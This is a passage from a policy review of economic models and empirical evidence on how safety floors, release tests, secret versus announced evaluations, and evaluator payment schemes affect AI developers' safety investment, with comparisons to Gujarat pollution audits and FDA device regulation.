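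Drug-style regulatory approval is hard to apply to AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the product is hard to define. A drug keeps its formula, whereas developers update their models and customers connect them to new tools. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some possible harms, and the harms may spread beyond the original user. Several companies may also help build one AI product, so a regulator has to decide which of them to regulate.

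### When several companies share the safety work

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a model maker and a specialist firm that adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical advice. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the model maker brings the technology up to some level of safety, and the specialist raises it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

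In their simplest example, every cost and revenue parameter equals 1. If the companies split the revenue evenly, each adds 0.25 to safety without regulation, for a total of 0.50. The table shows the results of their formulas for several floors, with revenue still split evenly.

| Floor | Model maker adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Model maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
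| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the model maker and 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.40 or 0.49 makes the product less safe than no floor. The model maker stops spending on safety because it knows the law requires the specialist to reach the floor. The specialist does more than before but has no reason to go beyond the floor. In this example, the floor backfires when it is set between 0.375 and 0.50. Safety falls by a quarter at the bottom of that range, and a floor below the range has no effect.

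Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, some floor slightly below the unregulated level of safety backfires in this model. The range of harmful floors is wider when the model maker's share is larger. They also report that the floor of 0.49 backfires under several theories of how the companies bargain over the revenue split.

A floor of 0.60 raises total safety even though the model maker cuts its own contribution from 0.25 to 0.05. A researcher who looked only at the model maker's accounts would see severe crowding out and miss that the product had become safer.

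The floors on both companies double safety and raise both companies' profits. Each company wants the other to do more on safety because they share the extra revenue, but in the model neither can hold the other to a promise. The specialist, which moves last, would do less than it had agreed to. Regulation makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation. The explanation depends on customers paying for safety, and is less convincing for harms that fall on other people.

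### Why another supply-chain model has no backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfire in a model with one model maker and at least two competing firms that use its model. The model maker first decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and then chooses how much to produce. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as when a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

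Because extra data has a constant cost per unit, each firm has a target for total safety and adds whatever the model maker hasn't supplied. If the target is 100 units and the model maker supplies 40, each firm adds 60. If the model maker cut its contribution to 20, each would add 80. A legal floor of 90 changes nothing. The firms already make up any shortfall below 100, so the floor gives the model maker no new opportunity to shift work to them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount whatever the model maker does, and fills the gap only when a floor forces it to.

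The effect of a floor also depends on when the companies bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their revenue shares before anyone invests. Once the specialist has to meet a floor, the model maker's work no longer makes the finished product safer, so it earns no extra revenue. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the fee after the model maker has invested. If a floor of 120 forces each firm to buy more data, every unit the model maker supplies saves the firm from buying one, and the firm shares part of that saving with the model maker through the fee. The floor therefore never reduces the model maker's investment in Tsoy's model.

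Tsoy also considers a floor on the model maker alone. If the model maker must supply 60 units of safety instead of 40, each firm cuts its own contribution from 60 to 40, and total safety stays at 100. The rule shifts safety work from the firms to the model maker without making the final products safer. Total safety rises only if the floor exceeds the firms' target. Laufer and colleagues would predict an increase whether or not the floor exceeds that target, because their specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives. Neither model predicts that a floor on the model maker would reduce safety. This matters because today's release tests mostly apply to model makers.

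Without regulation, Tsoy's model maker may spend too little on safety, because bargaining gives it only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. A subsidy could correct this. A very strict safety floor could make the firms stop using the model or drive the model maker out of the market.

Tsoy analyzes only ordinary errors, such as toxic answers and bad advice, not catastrophic risks. The analysis also assumes that the firms are identical and that the AI model lowers their costs without letting any of them take over the market. For catastrophic risks, where most of the harm falls on strangers, the firms would have much less reason to make up for safety work the model maker did not do.

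Both models also assume that the regulator enforces the floor perfectly. With a noisy test, a firm exactly at the floor could fail and a firm below it could pass. The specialist in the backfire example barely makes a profit at a floor of 0.49, so it might give up if it had to aim higher to be reasonably sure of passing. If the test often missed unsafe products, the specialist might do little extra work. The model maker would then be less certain that the specialist would supply the missing safety, so the size of the backfire, and perhaps its existence, would depend on the test's errors.

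### Rivals who speed up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three developers. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides at the start what share of its computing power to put into capability research, taking its rivals' choices as given. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A developer that does more capability research finishes earlier but has less time to learn how to make its models safe.

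A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the potential gains of all three. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier raises a developer's chance of winning it. If one developer finishes a year ahead of the other two, who are tied, its chance is 55%, up from 33% when all three finish together.

Each developer weighs the safety gained from another month of delay against the cost of arriving later. Gan measures the gain as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A developer accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

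Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values, the two terms are 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, so each developer requires a reduction of about 8.3%. As a group, the three would find a common limit that slowed them equally worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25%, because none would fall behind a rival.

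Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan raises every developer's safety share to see how much the audits could achieve.

| Share of computing power for safety | Share for capability research in the race | Risk of catastrophe in the race | Risk under a common limit on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
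| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The developers respond to the extra safety work by racing faster. When they learn more about safety each month, less hazard remains, so another month of delay removes less of it. That delay is no longer worth 8.3% to them, and they put more computing power into capability research.

Racing faster cancels only part of the benefit. Under Gan's assumptions, five times as much computing power makes safety learning about 1.6 times as fast. Interpolating between Gan's results for faster safety learning suggests that the risk would have been roughly 46% if the developers had kept research at 50%. Racing faster raises the risk to 53.6%, so they lose about a quarter of the improvement. Gan finds a similar loss, of 26% to 34%, when safety research becomes more productive instead of receiving more computing power.

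At a safety share of 25%, the developers put all their remaining computing power into capability research and serve no customers. This costs them nothing in the model, because Gan leaves out revenue from customers during the race. Real developers need that revenue to pay for their computers, so they would probably speed up less.

At the original 5% safety share, the common limit that is best for the developers as a group almost halts capability research. It allows only 0.06% of computing power for that research and lengthens the race from 18 months to 69. If the limit may delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the risk is still 47%, compared with 53.6% for the larger safety share without any limit. In the model, a moderate limit and a large increase in safety work therefore have similar effects on risk, and only a very severe limit lowers it to around 5%.

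Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the developers choose to spend 50% on research. Gan also runs a case with a 25% risk, in which the race is still much faster than a common limit would allow. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though not for this scenario.

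The most important limitation for understanding developers' own safety investment is that Gan sets the safety share instead of letting developers choose it. If they could choose, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because customers bring them no benefit in the model. The exercise shows what would follow if the Accord's audits led developers to spend more on safety, but it provides no evidence that they would.

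In other race models, the structure of the industry matters too. Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed. In Gan's own model, where each new developer brings its own computing power, two developers put 11% of it into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%. Gan also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two companies find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities. Published test results might make those capabilities easier to see, but a company could also learn from them that it had fallen behind.

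### A gate for a developer in a hurry

Gan's model has no release test, but a small change to the screening model shows how a race might alter the effect of one. Suppose safety work takes time, and delay lets rivals take customers. Release value then falls from R to R − Ds, where D measures how costly the delay is. Without a gate, the developer's best choice falls from L/c to (L − D)/c. With a gate it becomes

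s = [(1 − α − β)R + β(L − D)]/[c + 2(1 − α − β)D].

The table uses the same numbers as before, with D = 3 for the developer in a race.

| | Low-loss developer (L = 4) | High-loss developer (L = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| s without a gate, no race | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| s without a gate, in a race | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| s with a gate, no race | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| s with a gate, in a race | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The race reduces safety investment in every case. Without a gate, it nearly eliminates the low-loss developer's investment. Adding the gate raises that investment by more than the race lowered it, because the developer can't collect the reward for speed unless its system passes, so it has to do some safety work it would otherwise skip. The gate still lowers the high-loss developer's investment, but by less than without the race.

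This calculation leaves out rivals' responses, which are the main subject of Gan's model. It also assumes that all developers face the same test. If one developer had to wait for an evaluator and the others didn't, they could take its customers during the wait, so it might avoid a voluntary scheme. The calculation also omits test-passing effort, which would be especially tempting for a developer in a hurry.

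## Models of developers who know the test and prepare for it

Suppose the developer in the screening model can also spend on test-passing effort. This raises the miss rate from β to β + g at a cost of kg²/2, where k measures how hard the test is to fool. The developer then expects

s(1 − α)R + (1 − s)(β + g)(R − L) − cs²/2 − kg²/2,

and its best choices satisfy

s = [(1 − α)R − (β + g)(R − L)]/c and g = (1 − s)(R − L)/k.

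Gaming and neglect of safety reinforce each other. When g rises, an unsafe system is more likely to earn money, so the developer has less reason to make it safe. When s falls, the system is more likely to be unsafe, so fooling the test is worth more.

The table shows the low-loss developer from before (R = 10, L = 4, c = 20, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3).

| | No gate | Gate, no gaming | Gate, hard to fool (k = 20) | Gate, easy to fool (k = 8) |
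|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system is safe, s | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Increase in the miss rate, g | – | 0 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Chance of an unsafe release | 80% | 19% | 36% | 76% |
| Share of released systems that are unsafe | 80% | 37% | 57% | 83% |
| Spending on safety | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Spending on fooling the test | – | 0 | 0.45 | 1.53 |

At k = 20, the gate still raises safety investment and cuts unsafe releases by more than half. At k = 8, the developer invests a quarter less in safety than it would without the gate, but its total spending rises from 0.40 to about 1.8. A company that reported all of that spending as "safety and evaluation" would show a large increase while doing less safety work.

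The sign flips because gaming shrinks the gate's reward for being safe but doesn't change the loss from false alarms. With these numbers, the loss exceeds the reward once the total miss rate passes 83%, which happens when k is below 9. At k = 8, an unsafe system passes 92% of the time and a safe one only 90%, so a pass very slightly raises the probability that the system is unsafe.

This result is fragile, because rehearsing the test would probably also help a safe system pass. If the false alarm rate were zero, s at k = 8 would be 0.24, still above the 0.20 chosen without a gate. Crowding out happens by this route only if there are false alarms that preparation doesn't remove, such as those from faults in the testing software.

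Unsafe releases also become more common than without a gate if k is below about 7.7. If k is below about 7.3, every unsafe system passes, and the developer releases an unsafe system 85% of the time. If k is between 7.7 and 9, the gate reduces both safety investment and unsafe releases.

The high-loss developer (L = 12) doesn't game the test. It loses money when an unsafe system passes the test, so it has no reason to raise the miss rate, and it keeps s at 0.48. Gaming is therefore a problem among developers that profit even from an unsafe release, the only developers whose safety investment the gate could raise.

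### Effort moves to what the test measures

In the calculation above, safety work and gaming have separate costs. In a real company they compete for the same engineers, and so do different kinds of safety work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better with a weak reward, or even a fixed salary.

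Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers, five working on hacking and five on manipulation of users. An evaluator then starts to test for hacking only, and the developer moves three engineers from manipulation to hacking. Total safety investment hasn't changed, and the work is all real. Whether the public is better off depends on which hazard was more dangerous and how much those three engineers were achieving on manipulation. Holmström and Milgrom's argument suggests that an evaluator able to test only a few of the important hazards should attach less weight to the result, which is a reason to have the evaluator advise on deployment rather than hold a veto over it.

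Adding measurements can help even if developers can game every one of them. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan find that a scoring rule can lead people to choose real improvement only if no mixture of other activities would produce the same measured results with less effort.

Suppose a week of real safety work raises a model's score by 3 points on a set of published questions and by 3 points on a reworded set. A week of drilling on the published questions raises only the first score, by 5 points. If the evaluator counts only that score, the developer gains more from drilling. Now suppose the evaluator counts both scores, and a week spent guessing at the rewordings raises only the second, by 6 points. Matching one week of real work would then take 3/5 of a week of drilling and 3/6 of a week of guessing, or 1.1 weeks in all.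 The evaluator can therefore weight the scores to favour real work. With weights of 1.2 on the first score and 1 on the second, a week of real work earns 6.6 points, while a week of either drilling or guessing earns 6.

If guessing instead raised the second score by 10 points a week, a developer could match a week of real work with only 0.9 weeks of gaming. No choice of weights would then help, and the evaluator would need a new measurement or a test that was harder to game.

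Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people always try to raise their score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies pass-or-fail tests, where people invest only until they have a reasonably high chance of passing. They also may not know exactly how the test works. Both changes bring the theory closer to a release gate. A well-chosen set of measurements can then make real safety work the easiest way to pass, but it encourages that work only up to the pass mark.

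### Announced tests and secret tests

An evaluator can make its test harder to fool by keeping the content secret. But secrecy also changes how much honest work the developer does, and can reduce it.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares an exam to police on a road. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they have to decide whether speeding anywhere is worth the risk of a fine. Lazear concludes that secrecy works better when police are plentiful or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding, because drivers then obey the law on the whole road. When police are few and fines are low, secrecy leads drivers to speed everywhere, so announcing the locations works better.

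The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that can test for only two of ten hazards. Suppose a developer loses 10 for each tested hazard it has not fixed. If the evaluator keeps secret which two it will test for, the expected loss from leaving any one hazard unfixed is 2.

| Cost of fixing a hazard | Hazards fixed if the evaluator announces its choice | Hazards fixed if it keeps the choice secret |
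|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

Keeping the test's contents secret works much better than announcing them when fixes are cheap, but is useless when fixes are expensive. If the evaluator could test for five hazards, the expected loss from each unfixed hazard would rise to 5, and the developer would fix all ten even at a cost of 4 each. Lazear similarly recommends that schools announce what an exam will cover when learning is costly for pupils or monitoring is inefficient, and give advanced learners a vaguer test.

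In this argument, preparing for an announced topic is real learning. This might not hold for AI models, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train on them. An evaluator can partly avoid this by announcing the hazards but keeping the questions secret, much as the American hacking benchmark does.

Bank regulators face a similar choice about how much of a test to disclose. In a stress test, a regulator predicts how much a bank would lose in a severe crisis and makes it reduce risk if the loss looks too large. Banks have long asked to see the formulas behind the predictions. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argued in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks that the formulas measured badly.

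Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, study a formal model in which a bank picks either a safe asset, which always passes the regulator's stress test, or a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, but the regulator has only a noisy estimate and passes the asset if that estimate is above a pass mark. The bank always prefers to hold the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset would perform well enough in a crisis.

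If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is above the pass mark, ignoring its own better information even when it knows that the asset is dangerous. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank must weigh the chance of failing. Suppose it gains 1 from a risky asset that passes and loses 4 from one that fails. It then buys only if the chance of passing is at least 80%. Dangerous assets have a low chance of passing, so the bank avoids them, but it also avoids a worthwhile asset with a 70% chance.

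The regulator can correct this excessive caution by lowering the pass mark until worthwhile assets have a good enough chance of passing. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the mark, a secret test with the best mark is always better than a fully disclosed test with any mark, however strict.

Partial disclosure can be better still. The regulator might announce only whether its estimate is above or below a level higher than the pass mark. A bank told "above" knows it will pass and games the test, while a bank told "below" has more reason to fear failure and becomes more careful. Leitner and Williams find that this can be worthwhile when banks have a strong appetite for risk, because the regulator would otherwise have to fail many sound assets to keep banks cautious.

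For an AI developer, the safe asset could be a release restricted to vetted customers, and the risky asset a release to everybody. The developer usually knows more than the evaluator about what its model can do, so the argument for keeping the test secret applies here too. A secret test would make the developer restrict a model it privately thought dangerous, whereas a published test might let it release the same model to everybody with a passing result.

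The conditions that favor secrecy are harder to meet in AI testing. Leitner and Williams show that when banks differ enough and the regulator must use one pass mark for all of them, full transparency is better than secrecy. AI developers differ greatly in size and in how much they would lose from a failure. The best secret policy also requires the regulator to fail some banks whose assets it estimates to be good, because the threat of failing keeps the others careful. An institute that tests models only with the developers' permission would find this hard to do. The bank in the model also chooses between assets but can't make either safer, so the result concerns which systems a developer releases, and we can infer little from it about how much the developer invests in safety.

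### Tests that expect falsification

An evaluator that can't prevent gaming can allow for it when setting the pass mark. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) derives the best test when the tested party can secretly make its product look better than it is, as carmakers have done with software that lowers emissions during tests. In the model, the deception costs more the further the product is from the level it imitates.

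In one illustration, a product's true quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 2, and the evaluator wants to approve every product whose quality is at least 0. Approval is worth 1 to the maker. Making the product look d units better than it is costs the maker γd/(1 + d), where γ scales the cost of falsification.

When γ = 2, a pass mark of 0 would let the developer of a product at −0.5 falsify a pass at a cost of 0.67, for a net gain of 0.33. So the evaluator sets the mark at 1 instead. Reaching that mark from 0 costs exactly 1, which equals the value of approval, while reaching it from −0.5 would cost 1.2, so the developer doesn't try. Every acceptable product passes and every unacceptable one fails, but half of the approved products (those between 0 and 1) pass only because their developers falsified the results.

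When falsification costs less, even requiring the highest possible mark doesn't deter every developer from falsifying. At γ = 1.3, a developer could make a product at −0.5 look like a 2 at a cost of 0.93, for a net gain of 0.07. The best test gives that product a 7% chance of passing honestly, so the developer gains nothing extra by falsifying. At γ = 1, the evaluator must also reject some good products at random, so that developers of the worst products have less to gain from falsifying. The table follows from Perez-Richet and Skreta's formulas.

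| Cost of falsification, γ | Pass mark | Acceptable products that pass | Chance of passing for a product at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 7% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 9% |
| 0 | None is useful | 0% | 0% |

When falsification is free, the test carries no information. The evaluator then rejects everything, because the average product is below 0.

Evidence that developers prepare for a test is therefore not enough to show that the test has failed. At γ = 2, the test works perfectly even though a great deal of effort goes into passing it, and only makers of acceptable products make that effort. The effort is still wasted, and a maker whose product is exactly at 0 spends as much on looking better as approval is worth to it.

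Perez-Richet and Skreta treat quality as fixed, but their test could plausibly affect investment. A maker with quality between 0 and 1 would need less falsification if it improved the product itself, so it has a reason to improve beyond the level the evaluator cares about. A maker with quality below 0 gains nothing from a small improvement. This is less discouraging than the simple gaming model, where the evaluator doesn't adjust its test in response to gaming.

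To design such a test, an evaluator would need a good idea of what falsification costs, and nobody has published reliable estimates for AI models. The evaluator would also have to defend passing a few products it believed were substandard. A more practical suggestion from the same work is to look for falsification directly and give a high score less credit if there are signs of it. This helps most when falsification costs little, and it is the only approach that works when falsification costs nothing. An evaluator of AI models could compare a model's performance on published questions with its performance on new ones, and discount the score if the gap is large.

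### How to pay the evaluator

The miss rate also depends on how hard the evaluator works, and evaluators have their own incentives. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must submit to a private evaluator that the government licenses and pays. A thorough evaluator bears an extra cost of 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one never does.

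In this model, companies see how thorough their evaluator is before they decide whether to develop safely. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others adapt, developing safely only if their evaluator is thorough. The government can pay evaluators a *bounty* for each unsafe company they catch, or it can pay for *vigilance* by paying every evaluator and taking the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. The table gives an evaluator's profit when the payment is 1.2.

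| Companies | Bounty, thorough evaluator | Bounty, careless evaluator | Vigilance pay, thorough evaluator | Vigilance pay, careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Adapt to the evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties can't keep evaluators thorough if every company is adaptable, even though they look efficient because the government pays only for results. A thorough evaluator scares adaptable companies into behaving safely, so it finds nothing and loses what it spent on the work. Once evaluators notice this, they become careless, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a thorough evaluator would still never collect it.

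Vigilance pay solves this problem by rewarding deterrence. When companies adapt, a thorough evaluator earns 0.2 and a careless one loses its payment. The payment must exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 here.

Bova and colleagues also simulate 50 evaluators and 50 companies that tend to copy whichever of their peers are doing best. They focus on cases where society would prefer companies to be safe but competition pushes them to be unsafe. With bounties, evaluators end up careless and companies behave as if there were no evaluators. With vigilance pay, most evaluators become thorough and unsafe development falls sharply, but it doesn't disappear. Companies sometimes drift into being safe whatever the evaluator does, and then a careless evaluator earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2 (first row of the table). So evaluators become careless, and unsafe companies return.

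More generous payments keep more evaluators thorough, but evaluators then keep catching companies even when the risk is low and society would prefer faster development. In the simulations, a government that tests companies itself and is always thorough deters more unsafe behaviour than the market does, but it also slows far more harmless development.

The scheme depends on somebody finding out which evaluators missed something. Bova and colleagues say the government needs to monitor AI companies independently, which would be difficult for the small American testing centre. They also assume that the government pays the evaluators, but under the White House Accord each developer hires its own auditor. Bova and colleagues expect companies that set the price themselves to pay more to evaluators likely to judge them favourably.

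Evaluators may face something close to a bounty on dangerous models, even when nobody intends one. An institute that wins attention and funding mainly by exposing such models gains little in a year when developers, knowing it is thorough, fix their models in advance. Bova and colleagues warn about reputation systems that reward evaluators in this way. Their theoretical model is less informative about the size of the effect on safety spending, because it treats companies as either safe or unsafe.

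### A simulated market for evaluations

The models described so far have one or two kinds of actor. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. Each run has 40 rounds, each representing a month. In every round, the developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers and funders react.

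Dave and colleagues mainly study what happens if the evaluator keeps its test sets private. They measure the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs are closest to what the test measures. Language models play the developers, regulator and funders in some runs, while fixed rules determine their behavior in others.

When language models make the simulated developers' decisions, moving from public to private tests narrows the gap on 10 of 13 tests and widens it on the other three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widens on those three in all ten language-model runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When the developers follow fixed rules instead, the gap narrows on nine tests.

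The clinical test shows why. It mostly measures knowledge, but its private version gives somewhat more credit for reasoning. The simulated developers' models are better at reasoning because the full set of tests rewards it more. Their scores on the private version therefore rise, though they are no more useful to doctors. When Dave and colleagues scored the private tests the same way as the public ones and changed only how they reported results, the pattern disappeared.

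A private test can mislead customers if it measures a different mix of skills from the one it is said to measure. That warning is useful to people who write secret questions, but it provides very little evidence about whether secrecy changes what developers invest in. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities differently. The effect of changes in developers' abilities was indistinguishable from zero on 11 of the 13 tests. Dave and colleagues didn't separate the two effects in the runs with language models, and they didn't prompt the simulated developers to try to work out what the private tests rewarded.

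Customer satisfaction is also a poor substitute for safety. When Dave and colleagues counted only customers who care a great deal about safety, four of the 13 tests switched groups. Three of these, all coding or general tests, moved to the group where private questions widen the gap.

In a smaller exercise, the evaluator depends on the developers for money. Developers can pay to submit up to ten versions of a model and keep the best score, and those who pay also learn early what will score well on new tests. Keeping the best score is enough to inflate results. If the test's random errors are normally distributed, the best of ten identical submissions scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level.

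Dave and colleagues ran this version with language models only twice, and compared each run with a matching one without the payments. In both, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly, and the average share of developers' budgets spent on safety fell by about one percentage point. Even if the payments had no effect, two runs would agree on the direction of a change half the time. The market also became less concentrated in the runs with language models, while 30 runs with fixed rules suggested more concentration. Dave and colleagues regard neither result as established.

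More runs would reduce the role of chance, but the simulation still wouldn't measure the real market, because every result depends on assumptions about what each test measures, what customers want and how safety spending reduces accidents. The language models playing company strategists may also repeat patterns in their training text about companies. Such a simulation can uncover a mechanism that a simpler model would miss, as with the clinical test, and find the conditions under which it operates. Researchers can then look for that mechanism in real data.

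Dave and colleagues say it is unclear how their results apply to tests that can keep a product off the market, such as those of the US Food and Drug Administration. They outline, but haven't run, an experiment that would come closer to showing how such a test affects safety investment. In it, a developer promises to spend a certain share of its budget on safety, and a regulator later checks and penalizes it if it spent less.

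## Evidence from outside testing in other industries

Nobody has yet run an experiment on how a release test changes an AI developer's safety investment, and formal models predict opposite effects under different assumptions. Other industries offer firmer evidence because outsiders have tested factories, medical devices and cars for decades. In some cases, researchers randomly assigned firms to different kinds of test. In others, a rule changed for some products but not for similar ones, so researchers can compare the two groups.

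Most of this research measures pollution, injuries or crash damage, not what firms spent to reduce them. It is therefore better evidence on whether a test makes products safer than on whether it raises safety investment, though firms' actions often give a good idea of where they spent money.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. A bad report can lead to a fine or closure. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories that kept the ordinary system during the trial reported paying about 24,000 rupees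 for an audit on average. Taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

The trial included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
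2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

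Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors that this could happen. The table is based on the regression estimates for all pollutants.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Back-check readings within the legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits | 85% | 56% |
| Reformed audits | 67% | 62% |

Ordinary auditors tended to report figures just inside the limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-check readings at the same plants. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. The change therefore came from better incentives rather than better auditors.

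Factories then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visit, surveyors measured emissions in both groups and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants with reformed audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, against an average reading of 191 and a limit of 30. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. Capping the most extreme readings also shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

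The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the number of plants meeting the legal limits barely rose. In the screening model with a pass mark, a firm far below the mark has little reason to make a small improvement. Gujarat's regulator gave such firms a reason by saving its harshest penalties for the worst violations. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. Below 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Once auditors reported honestly, the dirtiest plants therefore faced the greatest risk of these penalties. An evaluator of AI models could create a similar incentive by reporting how far a model falls short, provided that the consequences grow with the shortfall.

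The trial compared two kinds of audit, so it can't show what plants would do with no audit at all. Duflo and colleagues tested their four changes as a package, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, so the payments probably had an effect of their own. A higher fee alone would probably have done little, because an auditor who didn't fear a back-check could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant.

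Although plants had a legal duty to file an audit, about 30% filed nothing in a given year, some because they were not really eligible. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the especially dirty plants in the ordinary system were choosing not to file. The same problem could arise in AI testing schemes that developers can decline to join.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they counted only equipment when estimating what factories spent on reducing pollution. According to 3ie, a research funder that supported the trial, the regulator responded to the results by changing its rules to make audits independent.

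### Removing approval and restoring liability

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence before sale, which costs its maker $75 million on average. A Class II device usually needs only a review showing that it is similar to a device already on the market, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. A Class I device generally needs no review, though its maker must register its facilities. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares these devices before and after the move with similar devices that the FDA did not move.

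Lighter FDA review brought in more medical devices. Rogers examines 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses. After the move, patent filings rose by about 140%, and the number of new devices that firms submitted each year roughly quadrupled. Submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among those with the most, so the old requirements had probably kept newcomers out. Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a weaker effect on patents, and the rise is not statistically significant in Rogers' preferred comparison, but the number of new firms filing patents increased by 72%.

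The safety results differ between the two moves. The table gives the number of reports the FDA received per device type per year before each move, and the estimated change relative to matched devices.

| Move | Outcome | Reports before the move | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II | Hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 |
| Class III to II | Deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 |
| Class II to I | Hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77 |
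| Class II to I | Deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 |

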